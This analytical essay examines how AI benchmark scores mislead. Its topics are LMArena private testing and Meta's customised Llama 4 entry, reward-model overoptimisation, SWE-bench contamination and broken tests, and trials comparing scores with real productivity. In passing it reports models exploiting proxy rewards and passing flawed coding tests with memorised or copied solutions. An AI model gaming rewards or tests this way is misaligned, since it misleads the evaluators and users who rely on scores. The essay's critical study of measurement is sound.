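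LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive after a model's release. If 3,000 votes have inflated a rating by 11 points, another 3,000 votes cast after release will roughly halve the error. But a company benefits most from a high rank on the day it announces a model, when most of the votes may still be old ones. A policy LMArena published in September 2025 addresses this by marking such ratings as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It lets every developer test several versions. Singh and colleagues had wanted a stricter rule that would make the site publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company could test at once.

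The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy for preferred companies. LMArena points to rules it published in March 2024 and adds that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Even if the rules are public and open to all, they can still favour companies that have many versions to test.

Private testing also gives developers prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When they trained models on different data mixtures, raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena prompts. There was little benefit on other tasks.

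LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. The researchers note that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena results. But that correlation describes existing models, and, as Goodhart would have predicted, it might not hold for models trained to do well on one of the two. The experiment supports the claim that a developer can improve a model on Arena-style prompts without improving it much elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of how many leaderboard places the model would gain from the data.

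### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of the models, Maverick, which put it in second place. The downloadable version was different and ranked 32nd a week later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests. The experimental version tended to write longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

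A fall of 30 places exaggerates the drop in quality, because neighbouring models often have similar ratings. Even so, luck in choosing among 27 versions is unlikely to explain it. A better explanation is that Meta had tuned the experimental version to what voters like. If so, the rating was accurate for that version, since people did prefer its answers, but it misled anyone who took it as a rating of the model they could download.

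heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. Meta's head of generative AI denied a different accusation, that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. LeCun had also said that he had little to do with the company's language models by then, so this is not a first-hand account of the work.

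### A true score that rises and then falls

Optimising a metric often helps at first. Gao and colleagues measured how far it helps when training a chatbot on human preferences, the setting where developers optimise a metric most directly. People compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to get high predicted scores. Because the reward model is only a proxy for people's judgement, optimising the chatbot too hard against it can produce answers that the reward model rates highly but people don't.

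Collecting enough human judgements to observe this would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges and called its scores gold scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the large one, and used these as proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

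They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. To describe how far either method had moved the system from its starting point, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right].$$

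Here $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the probability that the original system gives answer $y$ to a prompt, $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimisation, and the average is over answers from the optimised system. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Writing $d$ for its square root and $R$ for the gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, they found that

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

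The subscripts stand for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves to data. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rise slows and then reverses. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/(2\beta_{\text{bon}})$, and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1}$.

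For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so we can express the curve in terms of $n$, the number of answers sampled. The table uses invented constants, $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.25$.

| Answers per prompt, $n$ | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

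With these constants, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10, but a better one than not choosing at all.

The researchers derived the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results well up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. They also found that larger reward models had a smaller $\beta_{\text{bon}}$, so the gold score declined less under optimisation. More preference data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

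Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the language model starts producing answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. They point out that the gold score would keep rising if regressional Goodhart with ordinary noise were the only problem. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a higher score always meant higher expected ability, though by less than it seemed.

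The gold scores came from a program, so the experiment does not measure the further gap between the preferences people express and what they actually want. It also used models from the GPT-3 family. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Another curve fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

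Over-optimising a metric can do harm or merely stop helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the metric and the goal is extremely large. If very large gaps are common enough, choosing the highest scores mostly finds cases where the metric is badly wrong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that nobody can know the distribution of these gaps for a general-purpose AI system, or therefore predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. Developers can still detect the harm when it starts if they keep asking people to judge the answers, and stop when the judgements get worse, but this costs the money that the proxy was meant to save.

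### SWE-bench Verified and contamination

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can solve real software problems. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue description and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass tests that the old code failed and tests that check whether everything else still works. The model can't see any of these tests.

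OpenAI thought that many of the tasks were unfair, and in 2024 it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. The 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon reported scores on it with nearly every major release. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

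OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of all 500. The audit didn't cover the other 362, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

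In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that named the function differently failed. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One of these tasks came from a fix for three separate issues, but its description covered only one of them. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

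If all 82 tasks were impossible for a model working only from the description, it could score at most 83.6%. Leading models were already within three points of that. A model that scored much higher would probably have used information from outside the description.

OpenAI found evidence that GPT-5.2 had used information from its training to solve some tasks. The model solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software, which it had evidently learned in training.

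To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the official fix, and had it prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task after receiving only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5's prompts could give away the answer, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

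This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark is plausible near the ceiling, where a model needs inside knowledge to pass faulty tasks. It is less well supported for weaker models, which could still gain many points on the sound tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

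Contamination can happen without anyone aiming at the benchmark, because these projects are popular public code that developers would want in their training data anyway. It still raises the score without a matching gain in ability, and a company that benefits from the higher score has less reason to look for the cause.

### The recommended successor

In the same February post, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer, more realistic tasks from Scale AI. The same search for contamination had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. By July, the top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise began before OpenAI recommended the benchmark.

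OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the process. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and this put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

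Some of the faults were familiar, such as tests that demanded unnecessary details. But the engineers also found that for 9.4% of the benchmark, the tests checked too little, so models could pass with incomplete solutions. The February audit was unlikely to catch this kind of fault because it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with.

If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed what the tests required, or already known the solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

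OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the withdrawal came in the same week as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch. The tests in public projects were written to check one change, often after a long discussion that a model sees only part of.

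### Remedies and what they cost

Manheim suggests keeping metrics secret, choosing them at random, using several at once, or choosing them after the work is done. Each method makes it harder to optimize for a metric, but each has a drawback.

Secret questions protect against contamination, but outsiders can't check them for faults. OpenAI could find the fault in the `get_annotation` task because the description, tests and official fix were available. If a private benchmark contains such a task, its owner may never notice, and a developer whose model fails it can't dispute the result. Outsiders also have to trust the owner, who may sell access or have a stake in one of the companies being tested. One compromise is to keep the questions private but let independent auditors examine a sample.

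New questions solve part of the same problem without permanent secrecy, since the organisers can publish each set after use. But they take a lot of work to write and check, and scores from different years may not be comparable. Organisers can repeat some old questions to link the sets, but those questions may by then be in the training data. New questions also do little to stop a developer from optimising for the scoring method instead of the questions. Chatbot Arena gets new prompts every day, and the customised Llama 4 still did well because the voters' taste in answers had not changed.

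Using several metrics reduces the gain from exploiting a flaw in any one of them. A chatbot that pads its answers may gain votes but score lower on concision. The benefit depends on the metrics having different weaknesses. Ten multiple-choice tests all reward skill at multiple choice, so a developer who trains for the format can raise all ten scores. Anyone who needs a single ranking also has to combine the metrics into a weighted total, which becomes a new target.

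Choosing tests at random preserves some openness, because everybody can know which tests might be used. If an organiser has ten tests and draws two after developers have submitted their models, a developer who has prepared for only one of the ten has a 20% chance that it is drawn. Developers can still prepare for all ten, but that takes more effort and is closer to improving the model in general. Random choice also makes the result noisier, since a model may look worse merely because the draw didn't suit it. Losing for that reason can easily feel unfair, and Manheim warns that people who think a metric is unfair may stop trusting the whole system.

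If an evaluator chooses the metric after the work is done, developers have no specific target to aim at. But the evaluator can then pick whichever test favours a preferred model, just as a developer can publish its best score. Evaluators can reduce suspicion of such bias by recording in advance how they will choose the metric.

These remedies hardly help with noise. Even a secret, varied and randomly chosen test produces an inflated score if a developer can take it 27 times and report only the best result. Addressing that problem requires the rules Singh and colleagues proposed, or a second test for the winner.

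### When raising the score also raises the ability

Working towards a metric often improves the ability behind it. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose before it fell. In the selection example, a model that scored 20 points above average was still expected to be 16 points above it. But the Llama 4 episode shows that style can also matter a great deal, so LMArena went too far when it argued in its reply that any substantial rise in a rating has to come from a better model.

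SWE-bench Pro allows a rough test of the argument. Suppose 30% of its tasks are broken and the best model passed all the broken ones. Its score of 80.3% would still include 50.3 points from sound tasks. The leading score eight months earlier was 23.3%, so sound tasks contributed at most 23.3 points then. Sound tasks would therefore account for at least 27 points of the rise. Copied or remembered solutions could explain part of that, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

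The outcome depends largely on the easiest way to raise the score. On a coding benchmark with good tests and unfamiliar tasks, the easiest way may be to get better at programming. Once models can solve nearly all the sound tasks, the remaining points come from faulty ones, and raising the score means guessing what their tests require. A benchmark that was a useful target for a year can thus become a harmful one. OpenAI describes SWE-bench Verified in much this way, as a signal of progress that was strong at first but poor by 2026.

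A developer can check for this change by keeping at least one test out of all training and selection decisions. If scores rise on both the target and the held-out test, the gain is probably real. If only the target score rises, as with the models trained on Arena data, the gain is probably specific to the target. The held-out test stays useful only while nobody acts on its results. A team that discards a model for scoring poorly on it and tries another has begun to select on that test too.

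## Comparing benchmark scores with results in use

A company that buys a coding model wants its programmers to get more done, and a health service wants patients to make better decisions. A benchmark score helps either of them only if it predicts those outcomes. To find out whether it does, researchers must also measure what happens when people use the same model, and they have seldom done so. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system.

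### Experienced developers with and without AI

In early 2025, leading models could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that tested whether programmers work faster with such a model than without one, as these scores seemed to imply.

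The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent, including time on changes that reviewers asked for. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

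If $T$ is the time a task takes, the effect of AI is

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[T \mid \text{AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[T \mid \text{AI not allowed}]} - 1,$$

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
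| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers were slower with AI but believed it had sped them up. They could judge task length reasonably well, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged AI's effect on those times even after hours of using it, which is a good reason to distrust testimonials about AI tools.

The benchmark score and the trial result are compatible because they measure different things. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can produce a working patch on its own. The trial tested whether a developer who could write the patch unaided gains by having a model write it, then checking and repairing it. Suppose a developer needs $t$ minutes to do a task by hand and $c$ minutes to prompt a model and check its answer, and the model succeeds with probability $p$. If the developer starts again by hand after each failure, the expected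 time with AI is $c + (1-p)t$, which is shorter than $t$ only if $p > c/t$. With $t = 60$ and $c = 25$, a model that succeeds 40% of the time adds a minute on average, while one that succeeds 80% of the time saves 23 minutes. Developers who know their project well have a smaller $t$, so for the same $c$ they need a more reliable model to save time.

Becker and colleagues' own investigation fits this account. They found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and the unreliability of the AI. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

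The trial is weaker evidence about the size of the effect. Its 95% interval ran from +2% to +39%, which barely excludes zero. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which this result would not meet. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think AI could help a great deal.

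### Why the second trial was harder to run

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). They consider both figures unreliable and think they probably understate the time saved.

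METR's study ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

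A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 9 hours and the other five to 2 hours, reducing the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first five, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 10%.

METR's next design gave every participant AI and the same task, so nobody could hold back a task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result covers only one task, and it compares two models rather than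 work with and without AI.

### Patches that pass the tests

Real projects have a stricter standard than SWE-bench's automated tests, because a maintainer has to approve each patch. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model wrote each patch.

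The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

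Higher benchmark scores did not always bring a matching rise in maintainer approval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but maintainers approved hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. Most of the improvement was a shift from patches that failed the tests to patches that failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed on just three more issues than Opus 4, but its code quality improved. Judging by the benchmark alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that the larger advance came with Opus 4 rather than Sonnet 4.5.

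The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas human developers revise their patches after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. It also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small sample, it found a valid patch among the failures for only one issue in 27, but OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that unfair tests are more common than that. If so, the true gap is smaller.

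### Medical chatbots and the people using them

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) reports an Oxford-led trial in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave short medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

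| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question.

When a model works alone, it receives a full scenario in which somebody has already chosen the relevant facts. A person with a bad headache may not mention a stiff neck because they don't know it matters. In the trial, users often gave incomplete descriptions, and when a chatbot suggested the right condition, they did not always include it in their answer. If a chatbot names the right condition in 70% of conversations and users adopt it in half of those, only 35% of users get the right answer through the chatbot, however well the model would have done with the full scenario. The first row of the table therefore measures how well a model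 interprets a complete case. A health service that plans to offer the chatbot to patients needs the second row, which measures what people know after talking to it.

The models working alone outscored the people using them by about 60 points at naming conditions, but by only about 12 at choosing care. Better conversation would have fixed most of the errors in naming conditions but few of those in choosing care, because the models themselves chose the right care only 56.3% of the time. Even somebody who described every symptom and followed the advice exactly would often have chosen wrongly.

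The participants were imagining symptoms, and a patient who is really in pain might describe it better, or might panic. All three models are also old. A newer chatbot that asks better follow-up questions could help people much more without having more medical knowledge, and an exam score would not measure that improvement.

### Tests made from real work

Running a trial for every model is impractical, so some evaluators build tests from paid work and have people judge the results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the models by the standards they apply to colleagues, and the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a later round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models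 met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. That index ranks models against each other, so a high rank doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job.

In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 produced work at least as good as the human freelancer's on 15.8% of real freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the test came out. The 15.8% is much lower than Epoch's 65%, partly because the freelance test counts only whole projects, while Epoch's grading gives credit for parts of a task. The two results also come from different models and different work, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much work AI can do.

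### Results that need little inference

Unlike a benchmark score, a correct proof of a new theorem is direct evidence that a model can do mathematics. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, usually with Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others.

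In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written as about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and confirmed the proof the next day. Few of the usual doubts about benchmarks apply here. The solution could not have been in the training data, because nobody had one. There was also no answer key that could contain errors, and no way to bypass the checker. The theorem is true whether or not the problem is representative of others.

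OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 show what such checks add to benchmarks and what their limits are. An unreleased model worked on about 4,000 research problems, and OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of those problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI expanded this kind of evaluation after its existing mathematics benchmarks saturated. A model that can solve every exam problem and one that can also prove new theorems may both score close to 100% on such a benchmark. The score then understates the stronger model's ability, whereas SWE-bench Verified overstated how many patches a maintainer would accept.

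When a developer tests 27 versions of a chatbot and reports the best score, luck inflates the result, but a checked proof is still valid if it was picked from 4,000 attempts. Selection matters for proofs only when estimating how often the model succeeds, which requires counting the failures too. Results on 372 of roughly 4,000 problems amount to about 9%, which is remarkable if all 4,000 were hard open problems and less so if many were minor. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve.

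Lean can check only what somebody has written in Lean. Infobae, citing OpenAI's repository, puts that at about 42% of the main results, while the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) puts it at about 45% of the papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* cites Retraction Watch's report that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean's kernel would reject a proof with a sign error that breaks the argument, but it can't detect such an error in a proof written in ordinary prose.

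Readers also have to compare the Lean code with the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the checked code and the written paper did not correspond. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. So the theorem holds, but people who read the paper may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

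A theorem can also be true without being the one people wanted. OpenAI's model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, a result OpenAI described as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the official prize description rules out this type of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. Lean can't settle that dispute because it checks whether the proof is valid, not whether the theorem meets the prize's requirements.

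A proof checker's kernel cannot check whether a result is important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Mathematicians also value a proof for the methods and connections it reveals, and some of these manuscripts were so badly written that specialists struggled to follow them. Specialists need time to judge whether a result matters, as they do with human work.

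### Time, cost and setting

Most outcomes cost more to check than a proof does. The developers in METR's first trial worked for about 490 hours, or roughly $74,000 in pay at $150 an hour, before any analysis. Longer tasks cost far more. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate. A trial with 246 such tasks would cost nearly $2 million, and most professionals could not take the time off.

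By the time researchers have collected and analysed their data, developers have usually released better models. METR's trial ended in June 2025 and the maintainers' reviews appeared in March 2026, and neither included a model that is now among the best. Findings about people may last longer than findings about models, since patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms and programmers may keep misjudging their speed. But the 19% slowdown may no longer hold. By early 2026, METR thought developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year before.

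Each trial also measures results in only one setting. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which AI made programmers 56% and 21% faster. Both used artificial tasks, and in the first, programmers wrote a very basic web server, which resembles a lot of code that models have trained on. These results can all be correct in their own settings, so a company that does different work may learn more from a small trial of its own than from any of them.

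### When a trial's own outcome is a poor measure

Random assignment lets researchers say that AI caused a difference, but only if people keep to their assigned conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists ways this can fail, such as members of the control group secretly using AI, or a company updating the model halfway through. Suppose AI halves the time for 10-hour tasks, and people use it on a fifth of the control tasks. Those tasks then average 9 hours instead of 10, and the measured saving is 44% instead of 50%. In METR's first trial, the researchers found only three such violations in 54 screen recordings.

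Even a trial without such violations measures only the outcome its designers chose. In the METR trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. Some earlier studies measured productivity in lines of code, and by that measure AI would have appeared to make the developers more productive. Time is a better measure, but as METR's Nate Rush told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, it covers only one aspect of productivity.

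The effect of AI tends to be smaller for outcomes further removed from the writing of code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research in which AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and actual releases by 30%. The number of apps also grew, but downloads did not rise to match. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found one reason in data from 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews of new code took longer and more of the code needed revision, so part of the time saved in writing code went into checking it. Neither study assigned AI at random, but together they show how researchers can find large or modest effects from the same tools depending on which outcome they measure.

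People also change what they work on when they have AI. METR distinguishes AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work, and these can differ widely. In an invented example, a developer without AI spends 10 hours on a report worth $1,000. AI cuts the time for the report to 8 hours and the time for a small prototype, worth $150, from 10 hours to one. The developer switches to prototypes and makes ten in the same 10 hours, worth $1,500 in total. AI has made the old task 1.25 times as fast and the new one 10 times as fast, but the work is worth only 1.5 times as much.

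A METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers found a similar pattern. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The first trial gives good reason to doubt both figures, but the difference between them is what one would expect if people used AI for work they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

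## Judging AI research by its scores

Reviewers, funders and employers use benchmark scores to judge research as well as systems. They often take the best score so far on a well-known benchmark as evidence that the paper reporting it contains a good idea. That conclusion needs more support than the claim that the new system is better than its predecessors, because the system may be better for some reason other than the idea in the paper.

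### How the top score became a result

According to the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), AI had competing theories of intelligence for its first three decades but no shared standard for comparing them. From about 1987, funders, most notably the US defence research agency DARPA, pushed the field towards what became the Common Task Framework. Under this framework, everyone works on the same data set, and a program scores the results on examples that the organisers have held back. Researchers then had to get a better score rather than win an argument about the nature of intelligence.

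Benchmark contests could determine whether an approach thrived or lost support. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods on DARPA's first speech benchmark in 1987, which helped cause a long funding shortage. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat every rival at classifying the photographs in ImageNet, and much more money and many more researchers went into deep learning.

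Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, report on a 2019 workshop whose participants saw comparisons on public data sets as both the main measure of technical progress and its main driver. Many of them already worried that a gain on a single metric might overstate what a system could do. By then the standard for a publishable result had become quite low in some areas. Researchers in recommender systems often considered it enough to beat a few existing methods on one or two data sets and one or two metrics, according to Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*

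### Re-running the comparisons

A better score is evidence for a new method only if the old methods were tested on equal terms. A method's accuracy depends on settings that researchers choose in advance, such as how quickly a network learns, and finding good ones can take many trial runs. Researchers have good reason to do this for their own method but little reason to do it for the older methods they compare it with, known as baselines. Better settings may produce a real gain, but the same effort could have produced it for the baselines too.

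Recommender systems predict which films, articles or products somebody will want. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural recommendation methods from papers at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, because the others lacked usable code or data. They then compared these seven with simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user already liked, and tried 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the seven neural methods often performed worse than the simple ones.

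The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the share of cases in which the item held back for testing appeared among the top ten recommendations.

| Neural method | Data set | Neural method's score | Simple method's score | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Epinions | 49.5% | 66.4% | Recommend the most popular items to everyone |
| NeuMF | Pinterest | 87.2% | 87.4% | Recommend items similar to past choices |
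| NeuMF | MovieLens | 71.2% | 71.6% | A linear model from 2011 |

NeuMF lost to simpler methods by margins too small to show that the simple methods are better, but there is no sign that its extra complexity helped. Several later papers still used NeuMF as a baseline, so a method could appear to advance the field by beating it. On Epinions, CMN beat the methods based on similar users and items, but its designers hadn't compared it with a list of the most popular items.

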